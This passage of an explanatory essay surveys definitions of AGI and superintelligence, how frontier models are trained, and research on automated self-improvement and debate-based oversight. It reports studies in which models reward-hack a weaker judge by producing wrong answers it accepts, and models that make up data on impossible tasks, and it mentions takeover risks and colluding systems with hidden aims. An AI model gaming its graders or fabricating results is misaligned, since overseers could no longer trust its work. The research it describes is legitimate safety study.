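The formula is more useful for picturing intelligence as a scale with a maximum. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is incomputable, so real systems can only approach it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure in this loose way, placing superintelligence on a continuum between human-level AGI and AIXI. The team is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes both Legg and Hutter. They argue that a continuum lets researchers discuss how AI might move up this scale without fixing the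 exact score at which superintelligence begins.

### Levels measured against people

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that grades systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the performance thresholds as the 50th percentile of skilled adults for a Competent system, the 90th for an Expert system and the 99th for a Virtuoso system, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system at any of these levels can be narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and one that is also Superhuman is a superintelligence. The version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold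 as Superhuman Narrow AI and marks superintelligence as not yet achieved.

Prover therefore gets the highest grade for performance and the lower grade for generality, as Stockfish does. It loses the higher generality grade because it can't plan a menu or learn a new job. Its inability to lift a pan doesn't matter, since the general category excludes physical work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as simply present or absent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they prefer five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. There is also no agreed set of tasks yet for measuring the percentiles. Morris and colleagues discuss what future benchmarks would need to be like but do not build them, and whoever chooses the tasks will strongly influence the results.

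Outperforming every individual is also a weak standard, because people do their hardest work in groups. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable. With no limit on their tools, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

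Nobody will ever assemble that group of experts, but in some fields, long-unsolved problems can serve as a rough substitute. If a whole research community has failed to solve a problem for decades, that is reasonable evidence that such a group couldn't solve it either. By that standard, Prover might already be superintelligent, but only in mathematics.

### Lists of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing a century of mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores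 100 per cent counts as AGI. In October 2025 the team scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and the newer GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

Prover would get all ten points for mathematics, and a few each for reasoning, for reading and writing, and for speed. Its total might be 20 per cent, lower than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 earned only four of the ten points for mathematics. The mathematics tests only go as far as calculus, and GPT-5 had full marks on them, so Prover's greatest achievement would add nothing to its score. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define separately, in Bostrom's words. They also exclude motor skills on purpose, so a system could score 100 per cent and still be unable to cook.

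*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points because a simple average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

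A later scheme from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties of its own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. It proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of people each system beats on each faculty, with no total score. Prover would score high on one or two faculties and very low on planning and social cognition, which are much of what a head chef does. The scheme is still largely a plan because good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

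### Economic and scientific output

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Prover doesn't meet this definition because proving theorems is a tiny part of paid work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered another test, $100 billion in profit, which Prover might pass if its theorems led to better chips or ways to break widely used codes. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

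Definitions based on scientific output give equally mixed results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists several. One sets the milestone at discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which Prover would miss on a technicality because mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Another requires the whole research process, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment, and Prover can't run an experiment.

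Depending on the definition, Prover ranks below a crude trial-and-error program, level with the best chess engine, a fifth of the way to AGI, or possibly past AGI. These rankings differ even though Prover's abilities are the same in each case. Which definition is useful depends on why someone is asking. A restaurant owner can ignore Prover, but a government worried about its encryption should take it very seriously, whatever its score on the ability list.

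### Redesigning or replacing the concept

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds the same pattern with real systems and concludes that AGI is a defective concept. The paper draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing a loose everyday notion with a more exact one made for a purpose. Aguilera Briones wants a concept that people can use to decide publicly whether AGI has arrived. Its definition would need a test that a system could fail, a set of tasks fixed in advance, a named comparison group and rules that keep their meaning over time. It would also have to state whether the system must set its own goals. People should also know who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict and who may revise the definition.

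Aguilera Briones tested the definitions on the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could hold only if performance on selected tasks was enough. The claim failed under the ability list. Under the levels scheme, the systems qualified only as "Emerging", the lowest grade for AI, and the economic definition gave no clear answer. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the individual grades are weak evidence. But the conflict between the results doesn't depend on the grading, because the definitions use different criteria.

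*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, February 2026) argues for dropping the concept of AGI altogether. It argues that humans are specialists too, which would make "human-level general intelligence" a contradiction. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and people mistake these abilities for general intelligence because they can't perceive what lies outside them. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but ordinary software plays far better, so he is good only by human standards.

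Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to an earlier form of the argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

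The critics are right that real brains are not general, but superintelligence does not depend on humans being general. Bostrom's definition compares machines with people across the domains people care about, and it works just as well if those domains are a small fraction of the possible ones. If anything, the example of Carlsen shows how far performance can exceed the best human's.

Their substitute is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. On this view, Prover's kitchen failures would matter much less if a week of training could correct them, and a fixed test of present skills wouldn't show whether it could.

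For people worried about superhuman systems, however, SAI is mostly a new name for the same concern. An SAI could learn to outperform any person at human tasks such as persuading voters, breaking into computer networks, planning wars and designing AI. It might start out less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence, but it would soon catch up if it learned fast enough. The definition also covers tasks beyond human ability, where people would find the results hardest to check.

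Goldfeder and colleagues prefer specialized systems, which could reduce the danger. They would use different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, and a system that knew only about proteins would probably be unable to take over. But this safety would depend on companies choosing to build many limited systems, which the definition of SAI does not require. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect people to combine specialists into larger systems, which could restore broad abilities.

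SAI is also vague. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they fault the OpenAI charter's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. But measuring how fast a system learns also requires someone to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define that word.

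### Working without a sharp threshold

Better definitions would settle some of the dispute about dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Wording also mattered in the surveys, where the dates for "every task" and "every job" were seventy years apart. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

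Forecasting sites must state exactly what would count as AGI, so they choose criteria a judge could verify. These are usually easier to meet than what most people mean by the term, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the sites' forecast dates too early. In early 2026, the median date for AGI on one such site, Metaculus, was about 2033.

The usual reply to the charge of vagueness is that researchers can study a risk before anyone has defined it precisely. Engineers learned how buildings behave in earthquakes without first agreeing on what makes an earthquake "major". Some of the most worrying abilities are also more clearly defined than superintelligence and could arrive earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Frontier companies' safety policies similarly tie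 extra precautions to particular dangerous capabilities. Even Aguilera Briones accepts that research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems can go ahead without the label, but the label needs a fixed meaning when a law or contract depends on it.

The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect because engineers can learn from small earthquakes, which obey the same physics as large ones. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence may be very different from what extrapolating from today's systems would suggest. Tests on current models can therefore show how those models behave and whether a safety method fails on them, but a method that passes might still fail on a much more capable system.

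Automated AI research is probably the most useful of the narrower targets, because it could be a route to superintelligence and people can measure it now, by timing researchers with and without AI help or by tracking how much of a project a system completes alone. Sarma and colleagues propose that once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. People will disagree about what counts as "substantially", but they will be disagreeing about work that somebody can observe. Most of that work happens inside the frontier companies, and Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to share the figures.

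## How far is everyday machine learning research from superintelligence?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most machine learning research concerns problems far smaller than superintelligence, such as spotting tumours on scans. In a typical paper, researchers pick a task, gather data, train a model towards a numerical objective and compare its scores with those of earlier models. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and classes 92 per cent of them as empirical rather than theoretical.

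### A typical paper

Conservationists leave sound recorders in African forests to learn which animals live there, but they collect far more audio than anyone can listen to. In *DeepForestSound*, Dubus, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify which of twelve kinds of animal (elephants, three primates and eight birds) are calling in recordings from Kibale National Park, Uganda.

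The team assembled 46,043 labelled calls, mostly from recorders that ran in the forest in 2023. Software picked out sounds of roughly the right pitch and length and grouped similar ones. People then checked the groups. The team tested the model on 1,200 one-minute recordings made in 2025 at other spots in the same forest. Two annotators labelled these recordings by hand.

The model is an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a neural network that treats sound as a picture of pitch against time. It had already learned from a large general collection of sounds, so the team only had to adapt it, training about one million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does) instead of all 88 million.

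The objective is binary cross-entropy. The network estimates the probability p that each animal is calling. The penalty is −log p if the animal is calling and −log(1 − p) if it isn't, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

One measure of the models' performance is average precision, which equals 1 if a model ranks every recording with the animal above every recording without it. On elephants, the new model scored 0.961. Perch v2, a general model that covers more than 15,000 species, scored 0.117, and a detector built specifically for elephant rumbles scored 0.101. The new model scored highest on eight of the twelve animals, and Perch v2 scored highest on the other four, all birds. Retraining the new model takes less than two days on a laptop.

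Other papers follow the same pattern. *ST-GFM* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026) forecasts freeway traffic speeds up to an hour ahead. On one of its two standard datasets, its error was lower than that of twelve other published methods.

A better benchmark score is often weaker evidence than it looks. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compares top models on ten public benchmarks. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one simple check, such as winning on more than 60 per cent of the tasks or keeping its lead when up to a fifth of them were removed. The small gains reported across many papers may therefore add up to much less progress than they suggest, even on the tasks those papers chose.

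### How much research concerns safety or superintelligence

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most recent large count, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes, such as AI safety or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

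That count has no category for AGI or superintelligence, and most of the safety papers apply just as well to today's chatbots. The largest group, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge the work of systems more able than themselves, is closer to superintelligence. It has 164 papers, about 0.3 per cent of those the conferences accepted. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, and 8 on strategy and forecasting.

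Silva and Oduro (2026) made a second count in *Whose Safety?* to support their argument that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. They took 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, three of them on AI ethics. One language model screened all the titles and abstracts for papers that might concern safety or ethics, and another read those more closely and removed any that mentioned such concerns only in passing. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Only 28 papers in the six years were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy AI. Like the paper on elephants, 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated scores.

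The growth is more reliable than the percentages. Silva and Oduro ran a sample of papers through a second model, which agreed with the first on 98 per cent of them at the screening stage. The two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The percentages also depend on how safety is defined. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research between 2017 and 2022, but that figure uses a much broader definition, which includes work such as algorithmic fairness. Conference counts also leave out reports, blog posts and unpublished work, where a good deal of safety research appears.

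Still, on any of these figures, more than nine in ten papers are about something else. Conference papers are also a poor guide to where general models come from. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry accounts for over 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the companies behind the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes.

### How companies make a general model

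In the first stage, pretraining, engineers set up a large neural network with random parameters and feed it an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more likely.

The pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it as average surprisal, where the surprisal of a token is the number of bits needed to encode it given the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave one eighth costs 3 bits. In symbols:

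loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token in position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token based on all the earlier ones. Suppose the model assigned the tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, and the loss is their average, 1.75 bits per token. Researchers sometimes quote the perplexity instead, which is 2 to the power of the loss. In this example it is about 3.4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. This loss is closely related to the elephant detector's, which also penalises assigning a low probability to what turned out to be true.

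Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions or complete tasks. Companies train it further on sample conversations so that it responds like an assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions or writing software that must pass tests.

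In one common version, the model attempts the same problem sixteen times, and the checker gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each successful attempt more likely, in proportion to how far its reward is above the average (0.75), and each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to how far its reward is below the average (0.25). Over many thousands of problems, this raises the expected reward. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that no person wrote down.

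AI systems' ability to improve themselves is limited by how reliably their answers can be checked. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. They found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and does worse elsewhere. Results were strongest with formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs, and weakest when models assessed their own work. When a model grades its own answers, training can reward it for exploiting flaws in the grading. The survey's sample is weighted towards recent papers and can't show what companies do privately.

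In the last step, engineers turn the trained model into an agent. Chen and colleagues define an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop: it takes in the current state, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers once and stops is not an agent. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the loop. If the model writes a request to run a program, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The harness may also save notes to a file and load them in a later session, which gives the agent a form of memory even though the model's parameters don't change.

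Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the next token, and reinforcement learning raises the share of answers that pass a check. None of the training objectives is defined in terms of intelligence, let alone superintelligence. A company may have written AGI into its charter, but its aims affect the model only through the text and tasks that its staff choose.

### Scaling laws

Companies keep making models bigger because the returns have been regular. Plots by Kaplan and colleagues from 2020, which the podcast *CoRecursive* reproduces, show the loss on unseen text falling as a power law as researchers increase the computing power, the data or the number of parameters. In its simplest form, such a scaling law is

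L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation in training, and A and a are constants fitted to experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss.

If a = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. If E is 1 bit and the reducible loss is also 1 bit, the total falls from 2 bits to 1.89. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by another 11 per cent. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. The law is encouraging for companies because they can fit the curve on small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it, but each further gain takes far more computation than the last.

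It describes a fixed training method, but researchers keep finding better ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Researchers cannot tell from lower loss alone which abilities will appear, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard reasoning problem, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2. This large gain in ability cuts the surprisal of those tokens from 10 bits to 1, but it lowers the average by only 0.0009 bits. A model that predicted commas and common words very slightly better could lower the average just as much without being able to do anything new.

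Work done after pretraining also improves models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to leading companies' closed models. Even so, two models with the same pretraining loss can differ a great deal in capability.

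Nguyen argues more generally that regularities of this kind usually hold only in closely related settings. The same law of gravity describes a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, but deep learning has few laws that apply so broadly. A scaling law can forecast the loss of next year's model fairly well without predicting whether that model could run a company.

### Whether anyone has to aim at superintelligence

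Superintelligence has no bearing on the daily work of most people who publish on machine learning. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey written about ten years ago, called general AI "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research, which dealt with specific scientific and engineering problems. Dubus and colleagues could have written the same paper if superintelligence were impossible. Their elephant results even support specialisation, since a small model trained on local recordings easily beat a general one. A skeptic could reasonably conclude that speculating about superintelligence is separate from building AI.

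This fairly describes what researchers intend, but it doesn't settle what their work can lead to. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and it became the basis of both today's large language models and the elephant detector. Similarly, the pretraining loss doesn't specifically target programming or chemistry. Models learned both because these skills help them predict text, just as being able to do a calculation makes it easier to predict its last line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods companies use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, research could lead to superintelligence without anyone aiming for it.

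That argument establishes only a possibility. General ability has emerged from ordinary objectives so far, but mostly through training on text that people wrote, and a model that imitated its sources well would not surpass the best of them by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning can go further, because a checker will accept a correct proof that no mathematician has thought of. But no such checker exists for a sound foreign policy, or for most of what a good manager does.

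Much therefore depends on whether practice on checkable problems also makes models better at problems that are hard to check. If it does, current training could take a model past human ability in nearly everything without any change of objective. If it doesn't, companies will end up with models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming but ordinary at everything else, and the abilities that critics say current models lack would become much more important. Chen and colleagues give some support to the second outcome, since self-training in their survey did worse where nobody could check the answers. But they looked at whether self-training works directly on those tasks, not whether skill carries over from mathematics.

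Frontier companies choose their training tasks with general ability in mind, and in the interviews by Field and colleagues, their researchers tended to see a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. The by-product argument is more relevant to everyone else. Two papers can both report a better score on an ordinary problem but differ in how much they help the companies building general models. The elephant detector borrows its network from earlier work on general audio and probably contributes little to those companies. A method for cheaper training or more reliable automatic checking could be used directly in the next frontier model, even if its author was only thinking about customer-service software.

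## What do the researchers who work on superintelligence do?

Some researchers who say they work on superintelligence build systems that automate parts of AI research, hoping that AI will help make better AI. Others look for ways to supervise machines more capable than people. Because they have no superintelligence to study, they practise on today's models, usually by having a weaker model, or a person without expert knowledge, supervise a stronger one. Their methods mostly resemble those of the rest of machine learning.

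### Companies, safety groups and a workshop

The companies that say they aim to build superintelligence mean quite different things by the word. Safe Superintelligence still has the narrowest plan, a single product. According to its joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) in July, it had spent two years on a new research direction, and NVIDIA's chips would increase its computing power about tenfold. The company keeps its research secret. NVIDIA invested after seeing some of it, but NVIDIA also supplies the chips, so its enthusiasm gives outsiders only weak evidence that the research is promising.

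Recursive comes closest to Good's original idea. When Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million computing deal with the company, it described Recursive's aim as "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". Richard Socher, the chief executive, expects the company's advantage to compound as its research loops run by themselves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists other companies with similar plans, including Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Ricursive Intelligence (spelled with an "i").

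Meta uses the word "superintelligence" for a consumer product. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the first language model from Meta Superintelligence Labs as a step towards "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that can help anyone with what matters most to them. In September the company launched an agent that operates a web browser in Meta's cloud. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Alexandr Wang called the agent an early but big step towards the same goal. An assistant could be very useful to billions of people without surpassing the best human thinkers at any task.

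Microsoft AI's Superintelligence Team works on what it calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that address particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain and operate within limits, without much autonomy. By Bostrom's definition, such a system would be narrow AI, however well it performed. In June, the team's leader, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), announced seven new models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* and said that Microsoft was also building a "superintelligence lab".

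OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and disbanded it in 2024. The company's stated priorities now include automating research. Field and colleagues report that Pachocki has described a plan to build automated researchers that would improve AI.

People who study the dangers work inside these companies and at separate organisations. In October 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, held an event at which recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic. Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which pursuing it would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

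Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's software, which would break into computers and prove theorems more easily. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Better computer security would help with the stronger software but might be irrelevant to AI that people could not understand.

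Universities have also taken up the subject. The ICLR conference hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Tencent and Meta sponsored it, and most of the speakers came from universities. The organisers did not allow AI-generated papers. They wrote in their call for papers that self-improvement was no longer speculative and was "becoming a concrete systems problem".

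ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers on recursive self-improvement. One is about whether language models can discover scaling laws. Others are about improving agents' memory or building agents that get better at presenting academic papers. Recursive self-improvement has become a respectable research topic, but many who publish on it are trying to improve a particular product or method.

### Systems that improve AI

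In a simple self-improving system, an agent receives a short program that trains a small language model for five minutes. Suppose the program currently scores 0.950 bits per byte, a form of pretraining loss measured per byte of text, so lower is better. The agent reads the program and proposes a change, such as reducing the size of the training steps earlier in the run. It edits a copy of the program, runs it for five minutes and tests the new model on text outside the training data.

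The score is 0.946. The agent repeats the run with different random starting parameters to check that the gain wasn't luck, then builds its next idea on the new version. If that idea scores 0.961, the agent drops it and records the failure. Many systems keep several good versions instead of only the best, because two changes that each help a little may work well together.

The agent improves a different, much smaller model, while its own parameters stay the same. The loop becomes recursive only if somebody uses the discoveries to build the agent's successor.

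Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports results from a more elaborate version of this loop, which runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. On the five-minute training task, several dozen people working with hundreds of agents had produced the best earlier solution, which scored 0.9372. Recursive's system reached 0.9109. Starting instead from a deliberately plain program that scored 1.059, it reached 0.9344, which also beat the earlier best. Recursive cautions that its models may already have learned many of the published tricks, so the results do not prove that the system rediscovered them.

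The gain was smaller on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Recursive's system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, about 3 per cent.

Researchers use this contest as a stand-in for AI research at the frontier companies. METR (2026) explains that the work resembles real pretraining and that the public list of past records shows roughly how much human effort each improvement took. By April 2026, the list included four recent records credited to AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at a version of the speedrun by 18 models, some lasting up to eight days. The team was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work at a larger scale or be used in real training.

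That is a serious limitation, because a change that saves two seconds on a tiny model may do nothing for one that takes months to train. An agent can try thousands of ideas when each test takes a minute or two, but a company could afford very few full-size experiments. A frontier researcher therefore has to be much better at guessing which ideas are worth testing.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves according to a fixed, external test, as in the five-minute task. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the test or the standard for what counts as better. Nearly all the papers are about bounded self-refinement. The survey includes 139 papers on systems that do research themselves, by proposing hypotheses or running experiments, but people usually set the objective even for these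 systems.

Google's AlphaEvolve uses AI to propose changes to programs, scores each version automatically and builds on the best. Its discoveries include faster code for multiplying matrices, a better way to schedule work in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Google used them in its own infrastructure, so AlphaEvolve helped to improve the software and hardware used to build AI. Chen and colleagues consider it the clearest existing example of AI doing this.

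A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

Partway through, the system detected that its internal test scores were reaching record highs while its external score was not moving. It began to treat a high internal score as a reason to doubt a change. Any long research project needs this kind of correction, but the system could make it only because it had an external score for comparison, which may not exist in research on a new question.

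People still choose the research questions, and the evidence in Chen and colleagues' survey suggests that models are not ready to take over that job. In one benchmark, twelve frontier models judged 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions and overestimated how sound they were. In another, seven models were given tasks that could not be done, where the honest response was to say so. When the data they needed was missing, all seven made up data, though some disclosed it.

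### Debate and other forms of oversight

If AI systems do research that people cannot do, people will need scalable oversight to check the results. The best-known method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right.

In debate, one AI system challenges another's work so that a person can judge it. Suppose an AI system produces a 600-page design for a bridge, which a town councillor could not check. If a second system points out that a calculation on page 340 uses the wrong weight for a lorry, the councillor can look up the weight. The first system can reply, and each exchange narrows the dispute to something easier to check. The method depends on the hope that defending a false claim is harder than exposing it.

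Debate seems to help human judges a little. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Non-expert human judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve in a comparison called consultancy, where one AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

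The judges initially scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because about half began with a false belief about the general subject. After the debate they were still wrong more than two times in five. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

AI judges were less consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other tests with AI judges showed no comparable gain. This is a problem for research on debate because most experiments use AI judges in place of people, who are slower and more expensive.

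A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a single debate, because the model being trained can learn what they are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote a solution, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The writer's reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes gave a reward of 0.75. The team knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

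The writer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. The team then added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model, which argued against the solution and received whatever part of the reward the writer lost (0.25 in the example). With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer.

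Kenton and colleagues have good reason to care more about the stability than about the small gain of two points. On a task without known answers, nobody could see accuracy starting to fall or know when to stop training. The method also needed careful adjustment. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which may also keep a critic from explaining a complicated error.

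In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when debate works. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

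This may also explain why AI judges gained so little in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A judge can test a claim that a program fails on a certain input, but it can check less when two debaters disagree about the history of supersonic aircraft. If this explanation is right, debate will be most useful when the judge can verify a claim that settles the dispute, and less useful for questions of policy or strategy.

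Another approach has the two AI systems work together to settle their disagreement step by step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares this with debate for judges of different ability. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with cooperation, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. These results come from a single pair of AI systems. The result for weak judges matters because people would be very weak judges of a superintelligence. But cooperation is risky because two systems with the same mistaken belief or hidden aim will agree with each other.

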